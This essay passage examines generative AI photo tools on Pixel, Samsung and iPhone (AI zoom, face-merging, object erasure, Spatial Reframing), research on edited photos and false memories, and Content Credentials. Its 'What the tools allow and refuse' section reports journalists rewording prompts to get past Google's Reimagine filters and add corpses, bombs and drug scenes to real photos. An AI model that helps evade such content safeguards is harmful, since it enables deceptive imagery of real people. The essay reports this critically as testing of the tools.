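Early results were uneven. A 100× picture of a passenger jet, which Android Authority called the worst Pro Res Zoom photo it had seen, showed extremely thin wings and an engine that wasn't attached to either wing. An owner quoted by PhoneArena complained that text in an enhanced picture bore no relation to the original photo.

Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is way too good* (2025) compares photos before and after processing. In a photo of a hotel in Phoenix, a stain on the wall kept its shape and colour. In another photo, a Pepsi logo on a digital billboard looked roughly correct before processing and warped afterwards.

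Reviewers were also divided on the Pixel 10 Pro's moon. The same reviewer thought its pattern matched the moon in the sky, and found the old accusations "rather silly" now that Google was treating nearly every subject this way. The Tom's Guide reviewer checked with a smart telescope and found the craters convincing but "not entirely accurate", a difference an owner without a telescope can't see. A more specialised model might well do better on the moon.

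Six Colors' *When your camera’s zoom is an AI illustration* (2025) quotes the novelist John Scalzi, who argued that the results are not photographs but pictures or illustrations, in which the phone makes up details "that seem reasonable to assume are there". His description fits the jet better than the hotel, because a stain that keeps its shape in the enhanced version still comes from the real wall in Phoenix, as it would in any photograph. Calling the whole file an illustration overlooks the parts that still carry information about the scene, while calling it a photo implies that every part does.

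A year later, Dhruv Bhutani spent a week testing the newer model around Delhi. *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous* (Bhutani, 2026) describes a small stone building across a large park lawn, with a sign barely legible to the naked eye. The phone made the metal lettering clear enough to read, but it also put a faint pattern in the window panes beside the door. Bhutani looked closely at the real windows and found no such pattern.

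In poor light, the phone consistently turned text into gibberish. Bhutani tried a drinks can across a dim room, other lettering in the room, and a distant road sign at a dark time of day. The zoom handled carved stone better, bringing out the grooves around a floral carving above an arch at a 500-year-old step well, though with heavy smoothing in the shadows. Bhutani's explanation is that large sculpted shapes give the software clear boundaries to work from, while small print in a coarse picture gives it almost none.

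This fits the trade-off between accuracy and realism, since dim light leaves the model more possible words to choose from. When the Pixel 10 Pro launched, Android Authority had warned that noisier input makes a diffusion model more likely to reinvent whole details or even objects.

The pattern in the glass is more worrying than the gibberish on the can. Anyone can see that the gibberish is wrong, but the pattern looks like something a window might have, and Bhutani discovered the error only by inspecting the building. Someone who zoomed in because they couldn't get closer would never have known about it. Testers can report only the errors they notice, so the failures with text don't show that such errors are easy to spot.

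How often the model invents details is unknown. All these reports come from individual reviewers and owners who chose their own subjects, and people are more likely to share striking failures than ordinary successes. A better test would be to photograph a few hundred signs, facades and plants at 100×, photograph them again from close up, and count the details that differ. Google is well placed to do this because each shot already produces both an enhanced picture and one without generative AI.

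### What buyers knew, and when

Huawei explained how its moon mode worked only after people had accused it of cheating, and then only in general terms. As Android Authority pointed out, the name Moon Mode at least makes it fairly clear that the phone does something special for the moon. Vivo and Xiaomi put their moon features in separate "Supermoon" modes, which users had to select.

Samsung applied its moon processing under Scene Optimizer, which was on by default. When the Galaxy S21 Ultra came out in 2021, the company said that AI improved pictures between 10× and 100× zoom and that the phone merged up to 20 frames. It published a fuller explanation in Korean in 2022. Samsung released an official English translation in March 2023, days after the Reddit test, with a new passage about photographing pictures of the moon, according to 9to5Google. In the translation, Samsung said it was working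 to reduce "any potential confusion" between the real moon and an image of it.

Stopping the software from enhancing moons shown on monitors is an odd fix, because the software could still add the same craters to photos of the real moon, and testers would lose their simplest way of detecting this.

Samsung has repeatedly told owners that they can switch Scene Optimizer off, but doing so doesn't give them a fair comparison. Input found that with the feature off, the moon came out as an overexposed white ball, because the same switch also controls the exposure adjustment. Owners who tried it would naturally conclude that Scene Optimizer was recovering detail that the camera had captured. With a separate switch for detail enhancement, they could have seen what the lens and the merged frames produced without it.

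Google disclosed more than Samsung did, and sooner. It described the diffusion model at launch, before any scandal, and has since written that the software adds details the sensor "couldn't physically capture". Google's phones also save two pictures so that every owner can compare them, which Samsung's switch does not allow.

Google's advertising is less consistent. *Inside Pixel 10 Pro's 100x AI-Powered Pro Zoom Camera* describes the phone as "intelligently creating" photos, but also promises that shoppers can finally capture the world's amazing details. It recommends the zoom for photographing people at school plays and from the back row of concerts, without mentioning that the generative model isn't applied to people. When Boone and Rathi announced the Pixel 11 Pro, they wrote that owners would "be able to see even further", and credited the new chip and "our latest imaging models". Their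 announcement doesn't describe the zoom as generative, and a footnote adds only that results may vary. A separate page in Google's online store does explain that the zoom is generative.

The Pixel 11 Pro went on sale on 20 August 2026, and about a week later there was a partial lunar eclipse. New owners photographed it, were delighted by how crisp the pictures looked, and posted them online as evidence that they had bought the best camera on the market. *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature* (Kellen, 2026) reports that other members of a Reddit forum for Pixel phones responded with page after page of jokes about them. One person posted both versions of an eclipse photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, a poor picture straight from the camera and a processed one that looked professional.

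An eclipse is a more demanding subject than an ordinary full moon, because the Earth's shadow changes how the disc looks from minute to minute. Even a coarse capture would have shown the shadow's broad shape, so those pictures probably recorded the eclipse reasonably well. But the crispness their owners boasted about may have come from the phone's processing.

Kellen's impression that many of them didn't know about the generative processing comes from forum posts, and people who understood the feature had less reason to post. Even so, some owners of a phone that saves the unenhanced picture next to the enhanced one credited the sharpness to the camera. They had the evidence in their galleries, but they would have had to open the unenhanced picture and know what the difference meant.

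## Whether swapped faces and erased objects make a photo false

AI zoom is meant to show what was in front of the lens. People use Best Take or Magic Eraser because they know what was there and would prefer the photo to show something else, such as a family in which nobody blinked. Viewers draw many conclusions from a photo, and an edit usually makes only some of them false, so calling the whole photo true or false isn't very informative.

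### Merging people from different exposures

Google introduced Best Take with the Pixel 8 in 2023. The owner opens one of several similar group photos, taps a face and picks another expression for that person, which the software blends in from a different photo. According to Google's help page, the Pixel 10 also has an automatic version, which owners have to switch on. When two or more people are in view, one tap of the shutter may record a burst, and Google Photos may then merge everyone's best expression into a new picture without the owner choosing the faces.

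Add Me followed on the Pixel 9 in 2024. One person photographs the group, then swaps places with someone in it. According to *How we built Pixel's Add Me feature for easier group photos* (McHugh-Johnson, 2025), the phone shows the second photographer an overlay of the first picture so the two shots line up, then merges them. Maayan Rossmann, a product manager who worked on the feature, takes most of her family's photos and had trouble finding one that included her.

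The developers often tested Add Me by photographing one person twice, which produced pictures of people standing next to themselves. The software evidently needs two shots of the same scene, but the people in them don't have to have stood there together.

### Four friends and five exposures

Suppose four friends pose on a restaurant terrace while a phone takes five exposures over several seconds. After the third, Ben makes a joke about Carla that amuses Dev and annoys her.

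| Exposure | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smiling | eyes closed | smiling | looking away |
| 2 | smiling | smiling | smiling | looking away |
| 3 | talking | smiling | eyes closed | looking away |
| 4 | smiling | talking | frowning | smiling |
| 5 | eyes closed | smiling | frowning | smiling |

The software keeps exposure 2 and replaces Dev's face with the one from exposure 4. All four friends now smile at the camera.

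Much of what a viewer would conclude from this picture is true. The four were on that terrace together, in those clothes and in that order, and each of them smiled during those few seconds. Anyone who later needs to know whether Dev was there can rely on the picture.

But they never all smiled at once. Carla and Dev didn't smile together either, since Dev started only when Carla had stopped, and the same joke caused both changes. Each face is accurate, but a viewer can no longer see how the friends' expressions related to one another. The viewer might also conclude that the friends were getting on well. That may be true of the evening as a whole, but exposure 4 would have given the viewer a reason to doubt it.

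The dependence test gives the same result. If Dev had grimaced in every exposure, the final picture would have shown a grimace, so it depends on Dev's real expressions. But if Dev had smiled in exposure 2 along with the others, the final picture would look practically the same, so we can't tell from it whether they all smiled at the same time.

People still want the tool because it makes a good group photo much more likely. Suppose each of four people looks good in half of all exposures, independently of the other people and of earlier exposures. The chance that all four look good in a single exposure is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, so the chance that this happens at least once in five exposures is 1 − (15/16)⁵, about 28%. A composite needs only one good face from each person, and the chance that five exposures include them all is (1 − (1/2)⁵)⁴, about 88%. For a group of ten, the chance is about 0.5%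 without compositing and 73% with it.

### Erasing a bin and erasing a former partner

Magic Eraser and Apple's Clean Up remove whatever the owner selects and fill the gap by inpainting. BBC's *Google Pixel’s face-altering photo tool sparks AI manipulation debate* explains that Google's Magic Editor, which can also move and resize things, fills gaps with a model that predicts from the surrounding pixels which textures should continue across, based on what it has learned from millions of other photos. The model supplies the detail in the new background, though its guess is often good.

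Apple's first version of Clean Up ran entirely on the phone and often left visible flaws. In iOS 27, which Apple released on 14 September 2026, Clean Up can also use larger models in the cloud. Johnson tested an early release for *Apple’s new AI photo editing tools mostly work, for better and worse* and found that it removed strangers from backgrounds without trouble. MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App* describes a choice between a fast mode and a slower one for detailed scenes. Better inpainting also makes viewers less likely to notice a smudge where a person was removed.

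Imagine a photo of a woman on a seafront, with a litter bin in the foreground and her partner some way behind her. The bin covers 6% of the picture and the partner 2%. If she erases the bin, viewers will wrongly believe that the pavement there was clear, but they will still be right about who was there and where. If the couple separate and she erases her partner, viewers may believe that she went there alone. The second edit changes a third as many pixels but misleads viewers about something far more important.

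The importance of an edit also depends on what the viewer wants to know. If somebody had tripped over the bin and sued the town, erasing it would have destroyed evidence, while the partner might have been irrelevant to the case. An editing app can measure the area it fills, and perhaps recognise a bin, but it can't predict what people will later want to learn from the picture.

On its store page for Magic Editor, Google suggests hiding a pile of laundry on the sofa from followers by erasing it or enlarging the pillows until they cover it. This deceives the followers, but only trivially, because the phone's owner could have created the same impression by moving the laundry before taking the photo.

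### Invented content that the owner did not request

Someone who erases a bin from a photo knows what is missing, but the other two editing tools in iOS 27 can add things the owner never asked for.

Apple suggests using Extend to straighten a crooked horizon without losing anything important at the sides of the photo, according to 9to5Mac. When Johnson used it on a photo of a rally car, it added a wing mirror to match the one already visible, a sensible guess since cars generally have one on each side. In another photo, it added a potted plant to a side table that had none. The plant looked reasonably convincing, but Johnson would have felt uneasy about posting the picture on Instagram.

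Spatial Reframing simulates moving the camera within about an arm's reach after the photo was taken. If the viewpoint shifts to the left, surfaces hidden behind the subject come into view, and a model has to generate them. In 9to5Mac's *Apple explains the goal of iOS 27’s new AI features in Photos*, Apple's Della Huff emphasises that the tool generates new content only where the perspective has shifted.

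Despite that limit, it can still make up people. Johnson had photographed Apple executives on a stage from the side, and one of them was mostly hidden. When Johnson shifted the viewpoint, the software more or less made up a man sitting next to Craig Federighi. After the public release, TechRadar's *iOS 27's Spatial Reframing tool hallucinates a complete stranger in photo* reported that a Reddit user had reframed a picture of a horse and found a "random dude" in it. The original picture had shown a tiny bit of a hat.

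In both cases the software had some evidence that a person was there. A viewer of Johnson's picture would correctly conclude that someone was sitting beside Federighi, but would be mistaken about what that person looked like. Thousands of different faces could go with a scrap of hat, and the model had to draw one. Anyone who knows the executive would spot the mistake, but a stranger would not.

Apple has said that its app won't generate new pixels on the main subject's face. But Johnson was able to reframe a selfie in the early release and thought the face looked slightly uncanny afterward, which Johnson attributed to the AI filling in missing facial detail. Stretching the existing pixels could also have caused some of the effect, and Apple may have changed the tool before the final release.

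### From real smiles to generated ones

When Best Take came out, Isaac Reynolds of Google told the BBC that the feature wasn't "faking" anything. If one of the photos showed a person smiling, the phone's owner could use that smile. If none of them did, he said, the feature would not produce one. He called the result a "representation of a moment".

This limit is why so many statements about the four friends remain true. Google kept a similar limit in Magic Editor that autumn. Android Authority found error messages in the Google Photos app for edits the tool would block, including "Magic Editor can't edit faces."

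Two years later, Google Photos gained a tool that goes beyond what Reynolds described. In *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos*, Marzan (2025) invites owners to type requests such as "make Engel smile and open her eyes". The software then generates the change using other pictures of Engel from the owner's face groups, which Google Photos creates by recognising the same person across a library. Android Authority reports that the tool can also turn a smirk into a smile or remove a hat.

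Marzan calls these edits "accurate". They may well show accurately how Engel looks when she smiles, because the model has pictures of her smiling to work from, but she may not have smiled on this occasion. If Dev had scowled through all five exposures on the terrace, Best Take could not have produced a smile, but an edit made by typed request could have added one based on pictures from a wedding two years before. The photo would then also be wrong in showing that each of the friends had smiled during those few seconds.

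Google still offers the older tools, so a viewer can't tell from a Pixel group photo alone whether a smile happened when the photo was taken, a few seconds earlier, or not at all that day.

### Would a longer session have produced it?

Defenders of Best Take can point out that every face is real and that the owner wanted the picture. They can add that the camera might have caught the same scene in one exposure if everyone had stood there a little longer.

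This is plausible for many group photos. Under the assumptions above, four people would all look good in one out of sixteen exposures on average, so the composite may only save them a minute of posing. Blinks are accidents of timing, and few viewers care who blinked in which exposure.

The argument is weaker when expressions depend on each other. Dev smiled because of a joke that made Carla frown, so waiting for more exposures wouldn't have helped unless something else had amused them both. The software can't distinguish an unlucky blink from a reaction to what somebody just said. The argument also justifies too much, including a generated smile, because Dev might have smiled in a longer session even if no camera had recorded it.

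Add Me is easier to defend. Google's Michael Specht told Domus about using it with his family on a glacier in Iceland, where nobody else was around to take the picture. A tripod and timer would have produced nearly the same photo. Viewers would mainly be misled into thinking that somebody else was there to hold the phone, which hardly matters. The merging would matter more if two relatives had posed separately because they refused to stand together, since the picture would hide their refusal.

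The claim that the owner chose the picture is stronger for the manual version of Best Take than for the automatic one. An owner who replaced Dev's face by hand knows that the people in the photo weren't all smiling at once, while an owner whose phone merged the shots automatically may have forgotten that the feature was on.

Google's Magic Capture, on the Pixel 11, is also designed to get good group pictures without merging faces. It records a scene and picks out stills. Google says that a typical session analyses almost 400 frames, and PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) says the phone looks mainly for smiling faces turned towards the camera, interesting backgrounds and moments of action. Optional edits such as cropping and unblurring can follow. A still of a brief cheerful moment can give a misleading impression of a dull party, but everyone in it did look like that at the same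 time.

Rafal Mantiuk, a graphics researcher at Cambridge, gave the BBC a more general defence, saying that people want beautiful images more than real ones and that the human brain also reconstructs missing information. Like Specht's appeal to eyesight, this argument justifies changes to colour better than changes to content, since a person at the table would have seen Dev looking away.

Some critics of these edits overstate their case. Andrew Pearsall, a photographer and journalism lecturer, warned the BBC that even one simple manipulation "can lead us down a dark path", but one small edit doesn't have to lead to worse ones. Google's move from real smiles to generated ones does give his warning some support. So does Reynolds's refusal to name a line that the company would not cross, an idea he called an oversimplification.

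### What the tools allow and refuse

The best-known tests of such limits concerned Reimagine, a Magic Editor feature that Google launched with the Pixel 9. The user selects an object or area and types what should appear there. Google suggested uses such as adding autumn leaves or making grass greener, according to Information Age.

In August 2024 The Verge's reviewers spent a week testing what else Google's Reimagine tool would add. Johnson reports in *Google’s AI ‘Reimagine’ tool helped us add wrecks, disasters, and corpses* that they put car wrecks, smoking bombs, drug paraphernalia and sheets that seemed to cover bloody corpses into ordinary photos. The lighting, shadows and perspective usually matched. The reviewers had to word some requests carefully to get past Google's filters, and Johnson acknowledged that doing so violated the company's policies.

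The TechSpot article *Google's Reimagine AI tool works well, perhaps too well* reported that testers used the tool to make a real person in a living room appear to be taking drugs. Reimagine did not let users select people, so the testers presumably changed only the things nearby. A rule against editing a person's body or face therefore doesn't stop someone from changing what the person seems to be doing.

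Google told The Verge that its tools are designed to "respect the intent of user prompts", which can produce offensive content when a user asks for it, and that it was still improving its safeguards. It did tighten some safeguards in Pixel Studio, a separate image generator. After Google spoke to Digital Trends, the site could no longer get Pixel Studio to draw cartoon characters using cocaine, according to MacRumors' *Google's Pixel AI Image Creation and Editing Tools Are Kind of Terrifying* (2024). The Verge's tests show that these edits were possible in 2024. They don't show how the current version would respond or how often the filters worked, since Johnson gave no count of refusals.

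Some of the makers' other limits depend on what is being edited, and some on the size of the edit. In 2023, Magic Editor would not edit identity cards, receipts, faces or body parts, according to The Star's *Google Photos’ AI-powered Magic Editor will not edit ID cards* (2023). It also would not edit selections so large that the software would have to generate a lot of new content. Apple's cap on Extend also limits the size of an edit.

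Size limits help keep pictures convincing and prevent wholesale invention, but they are poorly suited to preventing deception. In the seafront photo, such a limit would be more likely to prevent the erasure of the bin than of the partner. Apple's rule against erasing the main subject suits this purpose better. It might well protect a partner who stood beside the woman in the foreground, but probably not one who stood in the background, where the software cannot tell a partner from a passer-by.

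### The people in the picture

When Google demonstrated Best Take, it edited a group photo so that someone who was pulling a face smiled instead. Trusted Reviews' *Google Pixel’s AI photo revisions are making me uncomfortable* cited the demonstration as one reason for unease. Most people would be glad to have an accidental blink corrected, but pulling a face is deliberate, and the edit overrides that choice.

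The same applies to a family in Google's *Look Your Best in Photos with Pixel Auto Best Take*. Eric Peterson wanted a holiday photo with his wife's relatives, who were visiting from Brazil, but his son tends to make silly faces instead of smiling. One tap replaced the silly face. This seems mostly harmless, since parents have always thrown away photos that children spoiled, but the boy may look at the picture as an adult and find no trace of his joke.

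A swapped face shows a person with a reaction they had at another moment, perhaps to something else, and a generated smile may show one they never had. An unaltered frame, even an unflattering one, shows how they did look in that company. The difference could matter to somebody who refused to smile next to a particular relative or at a political event. Lack of consent can't be the whole objection to these edits, because photographers have never needed their friends' permission to choose between frames.

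The editing apps let the owner of a photo decide whether to alter it. According to Google's *Edit your photos*, only adults with personal accounts can make edits by typing a request, and only the owner of the original photo can edit it in a shared album. The app warns the owner before sharing the edited version with the album. A friend who appears in the photo and dislikes their new expression can't restore the old expression in the album.

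The law has affected these tools mainly through rules on the data they use. In November 2025 Google was not offering typed edits in Texas or Illinois. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* noted that the feature requires face grouping and that Google had settled privacy cases over biometric data in both states. The Texas settlement cost $1.375 billion, according to PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos* (2025). Google did not confirm that biometric privacy was the reason the edits were unavailable. Frank Fagan, a law professor quoted there, said that both states' laws restrict how companies store, transmit and retain identifiers such as the geometry of a face. Such restrictions can protect the measurements of Engel's face, but they don't address whether a friend may edit a photo to make her smile.

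People who see the picture later have no say in the edit either, and they usually know less than the owner. If someone cuts a former partner out of a print, a grandchild who finds it can see that a piece is missing and ask who was there. If software removes the partner and fills in the background, the grandchild finds what looks like a complete picture of a woman on a seafront and has no reason to ask.

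Other edits remove things that only the people involved would miss. Kobie (2023), a technology columnist, has a friend who can't smile for a photo with his eyes open. Over 25 years Kobie has collected many pictures of him with his eyes scrunched shut, and others in which somebody stands behind him trying to hold his eyelids up. Kobie wouldn't give up these originals "for anything". Best Take could do little for him unless some photo had caught him smiling with his eyes open, but a typed request could now open them in every picture.

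## Whether edited photos change what people remember

If someone edited 25 years of pictures to open the friend's eyes, Kobie would still remember them scrunched, at least at first. Google defends such edits on the grounds that they match what the owner remembers, which assumes that these memories don't change. But people look at their photos again and again. If looking at an edited picture changes the memory, the memory will come to match the picture even if it didn't at the start.

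### A balloon ride that never happened

In 2002 Wade and colleagues showed 20 college students photographs of themselves as children and asked them to recall each event. One photo was faked to show the student in a hot-air balloon, a ride that relatives had confirmed never happened. The researchers interviewed each student three times and told them to picture the scene, and half came to report at least some memory of the ride. Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, and again nearly half of the participants claimed to remember the fake event.

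That half includes some very faint memories. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) counts a memory as full only if the person has some experience of recollecting the event, such as a mental image, and is also confident that it is real. By that standard, four of Wade's 20 students formed a full memory and six a partial one. Even the students with clear memories rated their belief that the ride had happened at only 67% on average. Across all the experiments in which researchers tried to implant a childhood event, Brewin and Andrews found that 47% of participants had some recollection of it and 15% probably had a full memory. A later analysis in Scientific American also argues that giving someone a false memory is probably much harder than earlier work suggested.

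Besides seeing the fake photo, the students believed that their families had vouched for the balloon ride, and the interviewers encouraged them to imagine it. In a follow-up with 44 young adults, 82% of those who read an account of the ride reported some memory of it, compared with 50% of those who saw the photo. Phone edits rarely come with persuasion from relatives or interviewers. They also tend to change one detail of an event that the owner attended recently, so the owner may have a good memory to compare with the picture.

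### False memories from AI-edited pictures

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) came closer to everyday editing. Two hundred people in the United States, aged 20 to 73, had two minutes to look through 24 pictures, or about five seconds per picture. The pictures included holiday views, a wedding and politicians shaking hands. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set.

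The second set differed between four groups of about 50 people each. One group saw the same pictures again. Another saw the set after the researchers had edited 12 of the 24 pictures with Adobe Photoshop's AI, for example by changing a woman's expression, removing melting ice or adding a military vehicle. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, made from the unedited pictures for one group and from the edited set for the other.

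Everyone then answered a question about each original picture, with the important detail masked. For example, they had to say whether they remembered the bride smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory. The table gives the averages for the 12 pictures that had an edited version.

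| Second set | False memories (of 12) | Correct answers (of 12) | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pictures | 2.3 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Videos of unedited pictures | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Edited pictures | 3.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Videos of edited pictures | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Edited still pictures, the kind that phone tools mostly produce, led to about 1.5 more false memories per 12 edits than unedited ones did, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The groups did about equally well on the 12 pictures that nobody had edited, which suggests that the edits caused the difference.

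The results for confidence are weaker. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call the confidence of people with false memories alarming, but they report significant increases only for videos of edited pictures. They do not report the rise from 4.5 to 5.0 for edited stills as significant.

The researchers also compared different kinds of edit, but did not test whether the differences between them were statistically significant. For still pictures, edits to people raised the share of false memories from 19% to 42%, and edits to surroundings raised it from 10% to 25%. Edits to objects raised it only from 16% to 21%. This might mean that changing someone's smile distorts memory more than erasing a bin does, though the edits to people also included changes of gender and ethnicity. The paper misstates the increase for surroundings in the edited videos as 2.2-fold, when the averages printed beside it (9.5%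 and 33.3%) make it 3.5-fold.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the edit replaced a memory. A participant who never noticed the bride's expression in those five seconds had no memory of it to replace, and may have answered from the more recent picture. Others may have remembered both versions and mixed up which came first. Psychologists have known for decades that misleading information after an event affects what people report about it, but Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues write in *The misinformation effect* that the mechanisms "remain debated".

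People also say they remember things that they only believe. Brewin and Andrews describe a Dutch experiment in which two thirds of participants seemed to remember footage of a politician's assassination, although no such footage exists. When the researchers questioned them further, 80% of these apparent memories turned out to be beliefs that the footage existed, not recollections of seeing it. Someone who concludes from an edited group photo that everyone was smiling also has a false belief, but may still remember the evening correctly.

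### What the viewer knows about the edit

People sometimes see a photo without knowing it has been edited. A phone may have merged the best faces automatically, or a relative may have shared an improved version. The balloon experiments are the main evidence on such cases, because the students believed the photo was real. Pataranutaporn and colleagues wanted to imitate unannounced edits, but they labelled what every group saw "AI-enhanced image". An unlabelled edit would presumably mislead people at least as much, though their experiment didn't test this.

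The study's participants were warned that AI might have altered the pictures, but the edits misled them anyway. Neither familiarity with AI filters nor scepticism towards the media made a detectable difference. But the warning was very vague. Even the group that saw only unedited pictures got it, so it didn't help anyone work out which details to doubt. There was also no unwarned group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the warning reduced the number of false memories. With a note that Dev's smile came from another exposure, viewers would know which detail to doubt, though they might not remember the note a year later.

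Often the person viewing an edited photo is the one who edited it. This case matters most to Google's argument, which assumes that the owner knows what happened and has corrected the picture to match. *The Benefits and Costs of Editing and Reviewing Photos of One's Experiences* (Henkel and Milliken, 2020) reports three experiments, with 54, 55 and 39 participants, who photographed scenes and then edited their own photos. In the first, cropping out objects or turning the picture grey had no effect on memory for the original scene. In the second, cropping improved memory for the objects that remained, apparently because it drew attention to them. In the third, a grey filter again did not harm memory. An earlier conference poster, *Does Editing Photos Edit Our Memories?* (Milliken and Henkel, 2018), had reported that people remembered less of a photo's content after applying a colour filter,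 but the later experiments did not support this.

These results are reassuring about older kinds of edits. People who see a black-and-white photo of a beach don't conclude that the beach was grey, and cropping adds nothing to the scene. Magic Eraser, however, fills the space left by a removed object with invented detail, such as plausible pavement, which the photo's owner could later remember as real.

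Henkel and Milliken also found that looking back at intact photos improved memory for what was in them. An edit that removes something takes away that reminder, even if it never creates a false memory. The woman who replaced her friend's hat with her own feared this kind of loss. Wu and colleagues interviewed her about her felt memory of the trip but did not test what she or the other participants remembered later.

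People can be misled by their own edits if they later forget making them, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect to happen. The nearest evidence comes from a study of writing. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each. Participants did some of this alone and some with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

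Participants were worst at identifying sources when the work was mixed. If the chatbot had helped with the idea and the participant had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than if the participant had done both alone. At that rate, someone who was right 95% of the time about work entirely their own (odds of 19 to 1) would be right a little less than half the time about the source of these ideas (odds of 0.95 to 1). Participants also overestimated their own accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

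An edited photo is mixed work too, since the owner takes the picture and chooses the change while a model supplies the new pixels. But people probably remember their edits better than these participants remembered their sentences. Each participant produced 40 ideas about problems the researchers had set, whereas someone who erases a former partner from a holiday photo has a strong reason to remember doing it. Small retouches, such as opening a child's eyes in one of 200 holiday pictures, seem much easier to forget.

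### Whether ordinary photos distort memory just as much

A defender of pleasing pictures can reply that people reconstruct an event each time they recall it, and that they make mistakes even without AI. In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people who saw the same unedited pictures twice still gave false answers about 2.3 of the 12 on average.

Genuine photographs can mislead people as well. Lindsay and colleagues told 45 students an invented story in which they had put Slime, a toy, in a teacher's desk as children. Some of the students also received their real class photo from that year. According to The Psychologist, 23% of those without the photo formed a false memory of the prank, compared with 65% of those who had it. Strange, Garry and colleagues write that genuine photographs have "a powerful effect on memory in their own right". A family album may have a similar effect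 over many years. In 1997 Schacter, Koutstaal and colleagues suggested that some childhood memories may come from a photograph the person has seen many times rather than from the event.

An unedited photo, then, does not guarantee an accurate memory. The false story about the Slime prank came from the researchers, and the class photo probably made it easier to imagine by supplying real faces. But the photo showed no Slime, so a student who later doubted the story could look at it again and find no sign of a prank. If someone had edited Slime into the photo, checking it would have strengthened the false memory. People use photos to settle arguments about the past and to check their own memories, and an edited photo is unreliable about whatever was changed.

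The reply also weakens the argument it is meant to defend. If memories shift easily, it means little that a picture matches one. Suppose the woman who added sunshine to her photo of a hot but overcast day remembers a bright blue sky ten years later. The picture then matches her memory, but this is not evidence about the weather, because the picture may have produced the memory. An untouched photo would also shape her memory, but towards the clouds that were there.

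She might not mind, because she cared most about the heat, and a sunny picture may help her remember it better than a grey one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that therapists could one day use altered pictures to make distressing memories easier to bear, under professional supervision and with the patient's knowledge. It can be reasonable to want a kinder memory. But wanting to shape what one will remember is a different defence of editing a photo from Google's claim that the edit is faithful to what the person remembers now.

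### An experiment with people's own photos

Nobody seems to have tested how generative edits affect people's memories of their own lives. The MIT Media Lab lists two related experiments, but both used chatbots. In one, participants watched a video of a crime, and a chatbot then asked them misleading questions. A week later they had as many false memories as immediately afterwards. This suggests that false memories created by a chatbot can last, but the experiment didn't test whether those created by edited photos do.

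A better experiment would begin with a real event. Researchers could take groups of friends on a day out, let them photograph it with their own phones, and film it separately as a reliable record. They would then randomly assign each person to one of four groups. The first group would keep their photos as taken. The second would receive copies with a few expressions swapped and passers-by erased, having agreed beforehand only that the researchers might process their pictures. The third would receive the same kind of copies with a note saying exactly what had changed. The fourth would make the same edits themselves.

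Random assignment matters because people tend to edit photos that don't match their memories. If researchers compared edited and unedited photos in existing albums, they couldn't tell whether editing had changed what people remembered or people had edited the photos to fit what they already remembered.

Participants would look through their albums every month or so. After a week and again after a year, they would describe the day in their own words without looking at the photos, then answer specific questions. For each answer, they would say separately whether they believed it, whether they could recollect the moment, and how sure they were. If everyday edits had half the effect that Pataranutaporn and colleagues found for stills, and answers varied as much as theirs did, a study with about 90 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

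The most important comparison would be between people who edited their own photos and people who left them unedited. If both groups remembered the day equally well after a year, owners could edit their pictures with little risk to their own memories, though the pictures might still mislead their grandchildren. If the editors had started to remember the smiles they had added, matching a photo against its owner's memory would be a poor test even for edits the owner had chosen. At the end, the researchers could show everyone the original photos. People who then recalled the real expressions would have kept the memory and only needed a reminder.

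## Whether labels and labelling laws inform the viewer

One group in the proposed experiment would get edited photos with a note listing exactly what had changed. Phones can already store such a note in the picture's file as a Content Credential, but it informs viewers only if it reaches them and they read it. Suppose the woman on the seafront uses a Pixel 10 to erase her former partner. Google Photos adds the edit to the photo's signed Content Credential and shows "Edited with AI tools" among the photo's details. That informs anyone who checks the details on her phone, but her relatives will see the picture in a chat or on social media.

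### From the phone to the family chat

A screenshot is the simplest way to lose the record of an edit, because it copies only what is on the screen into a new file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists re-encoding and "most upload paths" as other ways to lose it. An app re-encodes a picture when it compresses it again, often to save space, and the sender sees no difference. Someone who takes a screenshot because it is quicker than saving the photo unknowingly discards the only notice that the photo was edited.

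Someone who wants to hide an edit can do the same thing on purpose. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a platform could deter this only by treating any picture without a credential as suspicious, and then honest pictures would need credentials too. Most still have none, so the platform would have to treat the nephew's screenshot with the same suspicion as a forger's.

If the woman sends the original file and it arrives intact, the recipient may be able to read the record. Google Messages, a texting app for Android phones, began showing Content Credentials in early September 2026. According to *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026), the recipient can find them by pressing and holding the picture, tapping Info, and scrolling down to "How this was made". The app may report that a camera captured the picture, or that somebody edited it with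 or without AI. If the record doesn't settle whether AI was used, the app says the picture "may have been edited by AI tools". The heading doesn't appear if the file has no credentials, and it never appears in the web version of Messages.

Sood recommends the feature for pictures that look too good to be true. The seafront photo, which shows a woman by the sea, doesn't look that way, so nothing about it would prompt an aunt to press and hold it. Walker (2026), in *If you can't tell what's real or AI-generated anymore*, recommends C2PA Verify, a free Android app that reads credentials in files from any source. Both tools help people who are already suspicious of a picture, but convincing inpainting gives viewers little reason for suspicion.

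### What four platforms did with AI pictures

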